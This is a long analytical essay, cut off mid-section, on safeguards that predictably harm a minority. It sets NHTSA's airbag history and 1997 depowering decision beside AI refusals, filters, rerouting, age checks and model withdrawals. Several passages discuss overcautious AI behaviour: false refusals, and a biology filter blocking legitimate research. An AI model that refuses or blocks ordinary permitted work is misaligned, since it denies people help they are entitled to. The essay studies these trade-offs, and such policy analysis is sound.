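# Accepting AI safeguards that predictably harm a minority of users

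## What it means for a safeguard to harm a minority

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated in *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) that airbags had saved about 2,620 people by November of that year and killed 87, mostly in slow crashes. More than half of those killed were children. AI companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who turn to a chatbot for mental health support can meet such a refusal and feel abandoned. In each case, a safety feature works roughly as its makers intended, most people are probably better off with it, and a minority is worse off. Whoever makes or regulates the product then has to decide whether to keep the feature, change it, or let the people at risk opt out.

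A safeguard is a feature added to a product to prevent harm, such as an airbag, a refusal rule or an age check. Aggregate harm is the total harm across everyone affected, whoever suffers it. By that measure the airbag was a clear success in 1997, and it makes no difference that the 87 people it killed had something in common. An identifiable subgroup is a set of people who can be known in advance, from a trait or a situation, to face a higher risk from the safeguard. NHTSA's examples of "identifiable groups of people" included young children, people with certain medical conditions, and people who cannot avoid sitting extremely close to the airbag.

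The trait that defines a subgroup is often a proxy for the actual cause of harm. NHTSA pointed out that the people who died were all too close to the airbag when it began to inflate, but did not share a height, weight, sex or age. Many were too close because they wore no seat belt and slid forward as the car braked. Children and short drivers are more often in that position than other people. Something similar is probably true of chatbots. No company sets out to refuse people with depression, but a person with depression may use the same words as the requests the company trained its model to refuse.

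### Harm, inconvenience and defects

Complaints about safeguards tend to run together four situations that call for different responses.

A safeguard can fail to help some users without harming them. A frontal airbag does little for a driver who is hit from behind, but the driver is no worse off for having it. Similarly, ChatGPT can alert a friend when a user seems suicidal, and a user with no friend to nominate gets no help from this feature but isn't harmed by it. Such gaps justify adding other safeguards but not removing the existing one.

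Sometimes a safeguard inconveniences people. An adult has to photograph a passport to get back features that an age check removed, or a student gets an answer from a weaker model than the one they picked. These people lose something they would have had without the safeguard, though usually not much. But the passport requirement, a small chore for most adults, is a real barrier for someone who has no papers or is afraid to hand them over.

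Sometimes the safeguard itself injures the minority, doing them harm as serious as the harm it is meant to prevent. A child killed by an airbag in a 12-mile-per-hour crash would very likely have walked away from the same crash in a car without one.

Sometimes a safeguard harms people because it is defective. The Japanese supplier Takata sold airbag inflators whose propellant could deteriorate with age, heat and humidity until the metal housing burst and threw fragments at the people in the car. The resulting deaths were not a tradeoff between groups, because the inflators' tendency to explode protected nobody. The deaths of children near the dashboard did involve a tradeoff, because the force that killed them also filled the bag in time to protect an adult in a high-speed crash.

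AI products have plain defects too. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists a bug in the phone app that shows some users a button for verifying their age although their accounts are not eligible to use it. OpenAI can fix the button without letting more teenagers through the age check, but loosening the check so that it treats fewer adults as children would probably let more through.

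The line between a defect and a trade-off moves, though, because it depends on the designs available at the time. NHTSA insisted in 1997 that the deaths were "not a problem inherent in the concept of air bags" and blamed the designs manufacturers had chosen. Once a better design is available, the old one starts to look like a defect.

### The main kinds of AI safeguard

The most familiar kind is the trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests without an outside check. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be a hobbyist planning a holiday show or someone building a bomb, and a model with this training either answers in full or refuses. Refusing protects the people a bomb would hurt, but it fails the hobbyist, who receives a false refusal,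 meaning the refusal of a request that was legitimate and safe to answer.

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method that penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and otherwise rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can. The company reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness, but in its own example, someone with an honest reason to ask, such as a licensed pyrotechnician, would have got more help from the older model, o3. When asked for the wiring details of an electric firework igniter, o3 did the calculation, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers and suggested the manufacturer's data sheets.

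A filter is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classes as dangerous. Anthropic put a very broad biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filter is meant to keep the model from helping someone develop a biological weapon, so it protects potentially very large numbers of strangers. It also stopped people who wanted help with lab results or symptoms, and it still stops much professional drug research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can be stopped without having typed anything suspicious.

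Rerouting sends the conversation to a different model. When the biology filter fires, the request goes from Fable to Opus 5, which has less knowledge that a weapon maker could use, and the user sees a notice. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower, more careful model "regardless of which model a person first selected". This protects distressed users from a bad answer, but it may hurt those who had found some comfort in the manner of the model they chose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message, so the model can change mid-conversation, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

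Crisis messages show a helpline number to someone who mentions suicide, while alerts tell another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert feature for adults who opt in. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, trained staff review it, and a friend or relative the user has named gets a short notice that includes none of the text. Parents can get similar alerts about a teenager's linked account. These alerts protect people in danger of harming themselves, but they put at risk users whom the system misreads and perhaps also teenagers whose trouble is with the parent who receives the alert. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not reflect exactly what someone is going through.

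Age checks are meant to keep minors away from material such as sexual role-play, depictions of self-harm and dieting advice that could feed an eating disorder. ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as the hours at which someone uses it and how long the account has existed. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the restricted version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This harms adults whose habits look like a teenager's, and some have already complained of being stuck in the restricted version, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported. They can get out by submitting a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI had called the scheme "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

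Restricted access means the developer gives a capability only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that has the same underlying system as the public Fable 5.2 but is available only to approved cybersecurity and life science organisations. This protects potential victims of cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but is likely to harm competent researchers who work alone or for unvetted organisations.

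Finally, a company can withdraw a model. This stretches the definition of a safeguard, because the company only removes something and its motives are hard to separate. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that newer models now had the qualities people liked and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). That 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds a safety reason from people briefed on the decision: the company had found GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. Insofar as this was the reason, the withdrawal protects users prone to delusions or suicidal thoughts at the expense of others who believe the model was keeping them well.

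### Why it matters that the harm is predictable

Any safeguard with many users will sometimes hurt someone in ways nobody foresaw. The harder question arises when a developer or regulator can predict which group of people it will hurt, even if not which individuals. In 1996, NHTSA could not have said which children airbags would kill the next year, but it could say with confidence that some would die, and roughly where in the car they would be sitting. Once a developer or regulator knows this much, leaving the safeguard unchanged is a decision about those people. It may still be the right decision, but whoever makes it owes them a reason.

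AI developers are in this position more often than carmakers were, because one setting affects millions of conversations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. It considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

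Suppose, hypothetically, that a million people ask about a hazardous topic and one in a thousand intends harm. A good filter might catch 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly block 2% of the honest ones. It would then block 990 malicious requests and 19,980 honest ones, or about twenty false alarms for every true one. The company can calculate this before launch, and it can often predict who most of the wrongly blocked users will be, because they are the people who ask because of their work or an illness.

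Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and wrote afterwards: "We knew this would be frustrating for legitimate biology users". It defended the choice by saying that misuse of such a model could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. A biologist whose question went to Opus 5 was worse off than with an unfiltered Fable 5, but no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing. Whether the filter harmed that biologist depends on which of the two Anthropic would otherwise have done, and Anthropic says it would have delayed the release. The airbag cases don't have this ambiguity, because the alternative to an airbag was a car without one, and such cars were everywhere.

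### How far the airbag comparison holds

The comparison is strongest on three points, the first of which is that first-generation airbags and most AI safeguards are defaults. First-generation airbags were the frontal airbags installed before a redesign in 1998 and 1999. Nearly all of them inflated with the same force regardless of who sat in front of them, and federal law barred dealers and repair shops from disabling them. Most AI safeguards are also harder to escape than they look. Users of Fable, for instance, can turn off automatic rerouting, but a blocked question then stops the conversation.

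The group at risk was also known early, because manufacturers raised the problem of people sitting out of position before the government settled its 1984 rule on automatic crash protection. A redesign was possible too. NHTSA answered the manufacturers in 1984 by listing technical remedies that the rule allowed, and General Motors had already put two-stage inflators into about 10,000 cars in the 1970s. Advanced airbags, which adjust or suppress their inflation according to the occupant and the crash, grew out of ideas like these. Anthropic's biology filter is a close parallel. The company rewrote the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses and retrained it, and in its own tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

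The harms and benefits of AI safeguards are much harder to count than those of airbags. NHTSA's investigators could examine a wreck and conclude that the occupant would have lived if the airbag had not deployed. Nobody could identify the individuals airbags saved, but their number could be estimated by comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags. Evidence about AI safeguards seldom allows either method. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts on X about the changes to GPT-4o and its removal. All of them carried the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, and they record what people who objected chose to write. They are good evidence of what those users valued but cannot show how many of them were harmed. The benefits are just as hard to measure. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reports a 65–80% cut in responses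 that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, but this figure measures what the model writes and doesn't show how many people were kept safe.

Software companies can also usually fix a safeguard faster than carmakers could fix airbags. By 1996 manufacturers had put more than 35 million driver airbags into American passenger cars, and a better design for new cars did not help the owners of those. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours of first removing it in August 2025, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Retraining a filter takes longer, several weeks in Anthropic's case, but the new version reaches every user at about the same time. A software company therefore usually can't say, as a carmaker could, that a fix is years away, although it can fairly say that the fix may bring back the danger the safeguard was meant to prevent.

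Perhaps the largest difference between the two cases is that an airbag protects and endangers the same kind of person, someone in the front seat, while a biology filter burdens its users, often to protect strangers. The filter also has to withstand people who lie about who they are. Someone who lied to NHTSA to get an airbag switched off was mainly risking the lives of people in that car, but someone who lies to get past a biology filter may be risking the lives of people who have never used the product.

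## Airbag deaths: investigated crashes and national statistics

### Why the first few inches are dangerous

A frontal airbag has about a twentieth of a second to inflate. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006), a statistical report for NHTSA, describes a car hitting a rigid barrier at 30 mph. The bumper stops at once, but for roughly 50 milliseconds the cabin keeps moving at close to 30 mph and the people inside stay in their seats. The cabin then stops over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, while anyone without a seat belt keeps moving at nearly the original speed and hits the steering wheel or dashboard.

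An airbag has to fill before the occupant reaches it. Sensors detect the sudden deceleration and a control unit fires a propellant, traditionally sodium azide, which produces nitrogen gas. The gas drives the folded bag out through a cover in the steering wheel or dashboard. A belted person sitting 10 inches away touches the bag only when it has almost finished inflating, and the bag then gives way gradually as gas escapes through its vents. To fill in time, the bag has to start at a much higher pressure than it ends with, so the force is greatest over the first 2 to 3 inches beyond the cover, which NHTSA calls the "risk zone". The bag or its cover can kill a person whose head or chest is in this zone. First-generation airbags hit as hard in a 10 mph crash as in a 40 mph one.

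Babies in rear-facing seats were in danger for the whole journey, because a rear-facing seat in the front of the car always sits very close to the dashboard. Older children mostly ended up that close because of braking before the crash. Hard braking slows a car at up to about 1 g, which pulls everyone forward with a force of up to about their own weight. Most small children can't brace themselves with their feet on the floor or their hands on the dashboard, so an unbelted child could be up against the airbag cover by the moment of impact.

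Some short drivers, usually those under 5 feet tall, sat within 10 inches of the steering wheel because they could not otherwise reach the pedals, so they had less distance to travel before entering the risk zone. Anyone could enter it briefly, for instance by leaning forward to adjust the radio. Two of the drivers who had died by November 1997 had apparently blacked out and slumped over the wheel.

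### What engineers knew beforehand

Researchers simulated the danger to children in laboratories in the 1970s. Kahane cites a 1972 paper on the "out-of-position" child (one not sitting where the airbag's designers assumed) and a 1974 paper on a standing child. But analysts in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated the danger, expecting airbags to do far more good than harm for almost every group except infants. A 1980 NHTSA report concluded that "air bags will provide substantial crash protection to small children".

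When carmakers raised the problem again before the 1984 rule, NHTSA replied with its list of permitted remedies. Besides two-stage inflation, the agency has described options such as triggering the bag only at a higher crash speed and folding it differently. Some of these were available more than a decade before the deaths of the mid-1990s. By 1997 Mercedes-Benz was selling a passenger airbag that deployed in crashes of at least 12 mph if the passenger was unbelted and 18 mph if belted. Very few other airbags had a similar feature.

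In 1991, as passenger airbags began to appear in large numbers, NHTSA warned parents never to put a rear-facing infant seat in front of one. The first death of an infant in such a seat that it attributed to an airbag occurred in July 1995. Specialists knew that airbags also endangered older children, but a May 1995 NHTSA press release still reassured parents that airbags were "excellent supplemental protection" for most children. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010), 78% of parents surveyed in 1996 thought it safe for children aged 8 or under to ride in front of a passenger airbag.

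The force of the bags came largely from the decision to protect people who did not wear seat belts. In 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore them. The federal standard therefore required cars to pass a crash into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph with unbelted dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. A bag that can stop an unbelted man at that speed has to fill with a lot of gas very quickly. Small cars needed even more forceful bags, because they have less metal to crumple and so stop more abruptly.

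Of the roughly 2,620 people airbags had saved by November 1997, NHTSA estimated that about 1,800 (69%) had not been wearing a belt. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), the agency expected this share to stay above two-thirds once every car had airbags, if belt use did not change. The force that killed children was therefore meant mainly to protect unbelted adults.

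The official tests also missed the danger to small adults because they used a dummy of average male size. *Assessments of Air Bag Performance*, by Dalmotas, reports tests by Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, with both this size of dummy and a smaller one. In 19 barrier tests at 30 mph with a belted dummy of average male size, the forces bending the neck stayed well below the level at which engineers expect injury. The ministry then used a dummy modelled on a small woman, with the seat fully forward. In 13 of 22 tests of first-generation airbags, the force bending the neck backwards exceeded the injury level for a person of that size, and in four it was more than three times that level.

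Transport Canada also ran slower tests, at 25 mph, in which only part of the car's front hit a softer barrier. A belted person should survive such a crash easily, but the neck load exceeded the injury level in 8 of 12 tests of first-generation airbags, and the highest reading was above any in the faster tests. The car slowed more gently at first in these crashes, so the sensors sometimes fired the bag late, when the dummy's head was already touching the airbag cover.

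### How investigators attributed a death to an airbag

Crash tests can show that an airbag is able to break a neck. To find out whether an airbag had killed a particular person, NHTSA relied on Special Crash Investigations, its programme for examining individual crashes in detail. The programme confirmed its first airbag death in 1991 and its first child death in 1993.

Investigators had to establish that the airbag caused the fatal injury and that the person would otherwise have lived. They studied the medical records and the inside of the car to determine what caused the injury. To judge whether the person would have survived without the airbag, they estimated how much the car's speed had changed in the crash, and counted only cases in which the change was below 25 mph.

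NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists the cases individually. In one, from September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California was riding in the front of a Toyota Camry in a properly secured rear-facing seat. The driver braked before the impact, and the crash changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph. The baby died of skull fractures and a brain injury, which the investigators traced to the airbag, its cover and the back of the child seat. She very probably would have survived the crash without an airbag.

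The 25 mph limit is a rule of thumb, so the count may include some people who would have died anyway, such as a frail driver without a belt in a 23 mph crash. But it probably misses more airbag deaths than it wrongly includes. Dalmotas points out that an airbag releases the same energy at any crash speed, so it can kill in severe crashes too. Investigators leave those deaths out because nobody can say what would have happened without the airbag.

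NHTSA reviewed every child passenger's death in its national records and sent a team to investigate wherever the crash looked slow enough. It did not systematically review adult deaths, so the adult count is more likely to be incomplete.

By November 1, 1997, the programme had confirmed the deaths of 49 children, 35 drivers and 3 adult passengers, the 87 people mentioned earlier. Twelve of the children were infants in rear-facing seats. Of the other 37, 29 were unrestrained, including four sitting on someone's lap. Only 11 of the 35 drivers were known to have been wearing a lap and shoulder belt properly. Eighteen more deaths were under investigation, and about 80% of such cases had been confirmed in the past. The 2009 list includes 126 deaths from crashes up to the end of 1997, so NHTSA based its decisions that autumn on a figure well short of the eventual one.

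### Who was most at risk

Because a count of airbag deaths alone does not show how much airbags affected a group's safety, Kahane compared the confirmed airbag deaths with all frontal-crash deaths in NHTSA's national census of fatal crashes. The comparison covers crashes from 1990 to 2003 and includes people in seats with airbags in cars and light trucks from model years 1989 to 1997.

| Person in the front seat | Deaths caused by the airbag | All deaths in frontal crashes | Share |
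|---|---|---|---|
| Child under 1 | 27 | 42 | 64% |
| Child aged 1–5 | 80 | 158 | 51% |
| Child aged 6–10 | 37 | 117 | 32% |
| Child aged 11–12 | 2 | 34 | 6% |
| All children aged 0–12 | 146 | 351 | 42% |
| Passenger aged 13 or over | 9 | 3,899 | 0.2% |
| Driver | 78 | 29,361 | 0.3% |

The shares are slightly imprecise because a few of the airbag deaths happened in places the census does not cover, such as parking lots. Investigators also searched more thoroughly for child victims, which widens the gap a little. Neither problem comes close to explaining a difference of more than a hundredfold. Among infants in rear-facing seats, investigators confirmed 24 airbag deaths, while the census recorded 25 frontal-crash deaths from any cause. Nearly every infant who died in a frontal crash in such a seat would therefore have lived if the car had had no passenger airbag.

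Seat belts reduced the danger airbags posed to children but did not eliminate it. Among those aged 6 to 10, airbags caused 27 of 58 deaths of unbelted children and 10 of 51 deaths of belted children. Many of the belted children wore the belt incorrectly, for example with the shoulder strap under the arm.

The share of drivers' frontal-crash deaths caused by airbags fell sharply with height. Airbags caused 0.9% of these deaths among drivers up to 5 feet 3 inches tall, about 0.1% among those between 5 feet 7 and 6 feet, and none of the 3,442 deaths among those over 6 feet. The share was also about three times as high for drivers aged 70 and over as for those 55 and under. Kahane could not tell whether being a woman added any risk beyond being short, because the data included too few men and women of the same height.

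The most endangered drivers Kahane could identify were unbelted women aged 70 or older who were no taller than about 5 feet 3 inches. Airbags caused 7 of their 180 deaths, or about 4%, a smaller share than among children aged 11 and 12. Short drivers and young children were both identifiable subgroups, but most short drivers were probably still safer with an airbag, since 0.9% is small compared with the proportion of drivers' deaths that airbags prevented. For young children, the benefit of airbags would have had to be enormous to outweigh the deaths they caused.

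### Comparing cars with and without airbags

Researchers needed a different method to measure the benefit, because the lives airbags saved show up in the statistics only as fewer deaths.

Kahane (1996), in *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags*, used a paired comparison to look for deaths that airbags had prevented. Up to the 1993 model year, more than 90% of cars with airbags had one for the driver only. When such a car crashes with a driver and a front passenger, the severity of the crash and the strength of the car affect both people, but only the driver has an airbag. If the airbag reduces deaths, the ratio of driver deaths to front-passenger deaths should be lower in these cars than in the same models built before airbags were added.

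In the models without airbags, 2,516 drivers and 2,715 front-seat passengers died, a ratio of 0.927. After the same models gained a driver's airbag, 1,313 drivers and 1,567 passengers died, a ratio of 0.838. The ratio fell by about 10%, more than chance would readily explain.

This comparison uses only cars with both front seats occupied, which account for about a third of the deaths, so Kahane added a second method. Frontal airbags should make little difference when a car is hit from the side or behind, so if they save lives, frontal crashes should account for a smaller proportion of deaths in cars that have them. Antilock brakes also change the mix of crashes, which would distort the result, so Kahane left out models that gained them at about the same time as airbags. The two methods gave an average reduction of 11% in drivers' deaths across all crashes, with a plausible range of 7% to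 15%. The reduction was about 30% in purely head-on crashes.

NHTSA bases its figures for lives saved on percentages like these. The 11% comes from drivers' total death rates, so it already accounts for drivers killed by airbags, and subtracting those deaths from the lives saved would count them twice. But the estimates, as Kahane describes them, cover only drivers and passengers who are teenagers or older, so the deaths of younger children do not reduce them.

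The 1997 totals look less reassuring when split by seat. NHTSA credited driver airbags with saving 2,287 people, about 65 for every driver they killed, and passenger airbags with saving 332, about six for every passenger they killed, including children.

By contrast, Kahane's 1996 analysis found that children aged 12 and under had a higher risk of death in cars with a passenger airbag. The size of the increase varied widely with the method, and only some of the results were statistically significant. The finding was taken seriously mainly because investigators had by then identified 22 children who appeared to have died from contact with an airbag in minor crashes.

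In November 1997 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published two studies of the question. Braver and colleagues, at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared cars that had airbags for both the driver and the front passenger with cars that had only a driver airbag. Like Kahane, they used the proportion of deaths in frontal crashes. They found 18% fewer deaths of front-seat passengers than expected in frontal crashes and 11% fewer in all crashes. But children under 10 were 34% more likely to die in a frontal crash with a passenger airbag. They concluded that passenger airbags were killing more children than they were saving.

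The benefit also varied among adults. According to *Passenger air bags can kill children*, a university news summary of the research, frontal-crash deaths fell by 23% for men, 12% for women and 6% for passengers aged 65 and over. Graham and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis studied whether passenger airbags were worth their cost. According to NHTSA's summary, they found the cost comparable to that of many accepted medical and public health measures. Both research groups supported keeping the airbags and urged quick action to protect children.

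A regulator who looked only at the overall death rate could see airbags as a success even if they raised a child's risk by a third, because so few of the people who die in front seats are children. In Kahane's figures for 1990 to 2003, children were 351 of the 4,250 passengers who died in frontal crashes (about 8%), and about 1% of the deaths when drivers are included.

Even a breakdown by group would not have revealed the deaths of drivers killed by airbags. There were 78 of them among the more than 29,000 drivers who died in frontal crashes, and Kahane notes that preventing nearly all of those 78 deaths would make no visible difference to the fatality statistics. Only investigators examining individual crashes could find them. But their work could not have established that airbags were worth having, because they were looking for deaths rather than lives saved. For children, the investigations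 identified the cause of death, and the statistics showed that airbags did more harm than good.

The two methods did not settle how airbags affected older drivers. Kahane estimated that airbags reduced deaths among drivers aged 70 and over by 1.5%, with a plausible range from a 15% reduction to a 12% increase. An effect near zero could mean that airbags were irrelevant to how older drivers died. It could also mean that airbags inflicted fatal injuries only on people who would have died anyway, or that they killed about as many older drivers as they saved, so that the deaths they caused didn't change the group's death rate. Kahane thought the first possibility the least likely, based on experience with crash tests and investigations. Statisticians have since worked out how tightly such data can bound the number of people harmed, which a later section covers.

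### The latest totals

NHTSA published its last routine count of airbag deaths in January 2009. By then it had confirmed 296 deaths: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. It estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 people, about 95 for every person killed, compared with about 30 in November 1997. Around 60% of those saved had not been wearing a seat belt. That share was smaller than in 1997 because more Americans were wearing seat belts.

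Confirmed airbag deaths peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to one in 2008, after manufacturers redesigned the bags and parents moved children to the back seat. With so few cases, NHTSA ended the routine reports, but its investigators kept watching for new problems. Nearly 90% of the people whose deaths NHTSA had attributed to airbags by 2009 were in vehicles built before the 1998 model year. The agency's estimate of lives saved has kept growing and is now more than 50,000 over 30 years.

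## The 1997 decision to make airbags less forceful, and its results

By the middle of February 1997, NHTSA's investigators had attributed the deaths of 38 children to passenger airbags, and 22 of those children had died in 1996. The number was likely to keep rising as more cars with passenger airbags came onto the road. Advanced airbags that could recognise a child were still years away. The fastest remedy was depowering, which means making airbags inflate less forcefully, mainly by reducing their gas. On March 19, 1997, NHTSA loosened the federal crash standard so that carmakers could depower their airbags at once. It expected this to save children, but accepted that a larger number of teenagers and adults might die as a result.

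### Why carmakers wanted a different test

The standard limited the forces that a crash could put on test dummies, but not how hard an airbag could inflate. The hardest part to pass was the 30 mph barrier test with unbelted dummies, which cars had to pass both head-on and at an angle. Among other limits, the deceleration of a dummy's chest could not exceed 60 g, or 60 times the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted man thrown against a soft bag may "punch through" it and hit the steering wheel or dashboard, so using less gas tends to raise the chest reading. Ford told NHTSA in 1995 that the test would be difficult or impossible to pass with gentler airbags. By then most Americans wore seat belts, and Ford argued that protecting belted people should now take priority.

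Ford proposed lowering the crash test speed to 25 mph. NHTSA suggested keeping the speed and allowing chest acceleration of up to 80 g. The American Automobile Manufacturers Association wanted to replace the crash with a sled test, in which the car sits on a platform that changes speed by about 30 mph without hitting anything.

The association first proposed spreading that speed change over 143 milliseconds, but NHTSA tried this and found that a car could pass without an airbag. The association then offered a harsher version lasting 125 milliseconds. One car still met all the existing limits without an airbag, and another narrowly failed. NHTSA therefore added limits on the forces in the dummy's neck, which the association had also suggested. The tested cars could not meet these limits without an airbag, so carmakers could not depower an airbag until it was useless. But the neck limits applied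 to a dummy the size of an average man, and the rule did not require carmakers to show that their new airbags were safer for children.

The sled test was much easier than the barrier test. NHTSA later estimated that it was about as severe as hitting a barrier at 22 mph. It did not test how the front of the car crumpled. It also did not test whether the car's sensors fired the airbag in time, because technicians set off every airbag at the same fixed moment. NHTSA listed most of these faults in its rule and called a real crash the better test, but it chose the sled because carmakers could run many more sled tests than crash tests in the same time. No carmaker planned to use the 80 g option, which the association said would have let carmakers depower airbags in only 31% of vehicles.

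### What NHTSA expected to happen

NHTSA's forecast covered the vehicles of one model year over their whole life on the road. The agency estimated that, if children kept dying at the then-current rate, first-generation airbags in those vehicles would kill 140 children, 33 of them infants in rear-facing seats and 107 of them older.

NHTSA's engineers had run 89 tests in 1996 to estimate how many of these deaths depowering would prevent. Some tests used child dummies standing at the dashboard, leaning over it or sitting on the floor in front of it. The engineers converted the forces on the dummies' necks into probabilities of death and, according to Kahane, concluded that depowering by 20 to 35% could prevent about 44% of the deaths of children who were too close to the airbag. The 47 lives in the forecast are 44% of the 107 older children. NHTSA counted no benefit for infants because it had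 not tested depowered airbags with rear-facing seats.

The table gives the forecast for depowering of up to 35%.

| People in the front seat | Expected effect over the life of one model year's vehicles |
|---|---|
| Children | 47 of 140 airbag deaths avoided |
| Drivers too close to the airbag | A large portion of 25 airbag deaths avoided |
| Adult passengers too close to the airbag | Almost all of 7 airbag deaths avoided |
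| Belted adult passengers | 4–22 more saved |
| Other teenage and adult passengers | 34–280 fewer saved |
| Other drivers | 16–151 fewer saved |

Added up, these figures range from a net gain of about 50 lives to a net loss of about 350.

Much of this uncertainty came from not knowing how well barrier tests represent real crashes. NHTSA's tests showed higher chest forces with depowered airbags in crashes like the barrier test, but the agency judged that only about 34% of fatal frontal crashes closely resemble that test. In many of the others, only part of the car's front hits something, and the effect of depowered airbags in those crashes was unknown. NHTSA calculated the loss both as if it occurred in only that 34% and as if it occurred in all fatal frontal crashes. This alone makes the high estimate about three times the low one. Most of the remaining difference comes from using two statistical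 methods to convert extra chest force into deaths. Both ends of the range also depended on how much gas carmakers would remove. If they removed more than 35%, more children would live but more adults would die.

The carmakers thought the forecast was far too pessimistic. Their association estimated that the barrier test represents about 10% of fatal crashes and that depowering would save 215 to 330 small, unbelted drivers. NHTSA replied that this estimate of lives saved implied hundreds of airbag deaths in slow crashes, but its investigators could not find those deaths.

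Some evidence also came from Australia, where the Holden Commodore had a less forceful airbag. If its advantage in preventing moderate injuries had carried over to deaths, similar airbags in America could have saved 643 belted people a year. NHTSA reasonably declined to rely on this figure. There were few cases, and it also took a harder crash to set off the Holden's airbag, so the agency could not tell how much of the advantage came from lower force.

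### The reasons for accepting a possible net loss

NHTSA stated that saving the children would justify the rule "even if the net effect were negative". It gave three reasons.

One reason for the decision was that a safety device should not kill a significant number of people in crashes that would otherwise have done them no serious harm. NHTSA contrasted airbags with seat belts, which can break a rib in a severe crash but probably save that person from a worse injury. A child killed by an airbag in a slow crash got no benefit from a device that protected other people in other crashes.

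The distinction is real, but a regulator can't use it to decide how many other lives to give up. At the high end of the forecast, depowering would have led to the deaths of about nine teenagers and adults for each child saved. NHTSA didn't say what ratio would have changed its mind. Its reasoning also gives extra weight to deaths that an investigator can trace to the device. Nobody can identify the unbelted driver who dies hitting the steering wheel because his airbag was slightly too soft. NHTSA's first reason depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which a later section discusses.

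NHTSA also argued that children deserve priority because they are less able than adults to judge a risk and act on it. It had long applied this principle to school buses. The oldest of the 38 children was nine. Unbelted teenagers and adults could protect themselves by buckling up, as the law in 49 states required.

Parents could also have protected their children by putting them in the back seat. But a child who dies because a parent didn't know this has paid for someone else's mistake, so the argument holds up fairly well for children. It works less well for the people on the losing side. Kahane's account of the forecast gives a 0.3–2.7% increase in deaths among belted drivers, compared with only 0.04–0.6% among unbelted drivers. The belted drivers were already doing what NHTSA asked of them. (Unbelted passengers faced by far the largest increase, at 1.9–15.6%.)

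People in their teens and twenties make up about 40% of the unbelted people killed in frontal crashes. In September 1998, when NHTSA wanted to bring back a tougher test, it argued that good airbags would help young people survive "their risk-prone years". The argument is good, and it applied equally in March 1997.

The third reason was public acceptance. NHTSA feared that airbags that killed children in minor crashes would discredit airbags altogether. Ricardo Martinez, the trauma doctor who ran the agency, was trying both to reduce the danger and to preserve public trust, according to the National Academies' case study of his decisions, *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026). Congress had already made airbags compulsory in new cars, but it could change the law, and frightened owners could try to have their airbags disconnected.

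This was a prediction about public behaviour, and NHTSA gave no estimate of how many people would turn against airbags if it did nothing. A rough calculation shows how large the reaction would have had to be. NHTSA expected airbags to save more than 3,000 people a year once every vehicle had them, and one model year's vehicles would save about that many over their life. A net loss of 350 lives is a little under an eighth of 3,000. So even in the worst case, depowering would have been worthwhile if it stopped owners from disconnecting about one airbag in eight. In 1997 that was a conceivable level of backlash, though far from certain. (The evidence on how people react to harmful safety devices comes in a later section.)

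A regulator's appeal to public acceptance can be dangerous, because it can justify making almost any product worse if the public is frightened enough. NHTSA limited this danger somewhat by making the 1997 change temporary.

None of the three reasons fits drivers very well. NHTSA knew of only three drivers killed by airbags in 1996, and the number did not appear to be growing. It forecast that depowering would save at most 25 drivers who sat too close, while 16 to 151 others would die. AVS Technologies, a component manufacturer, urged NHTSA to leave driver airbags alone and suggested adjustable steering columns for short drivers. NHTSA included driver airbags anyway, to help small women and older people and to reduce arm injuries, though it admitted that it had much less data about drivers.

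### The parents who opposed the rule

More than 160 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most supported making airbags less forceful. Supporters included the carmakers, the insurers' research institute and several safety groups. One of the few opponents was the Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings, whose members included parents of children killed by airbags.

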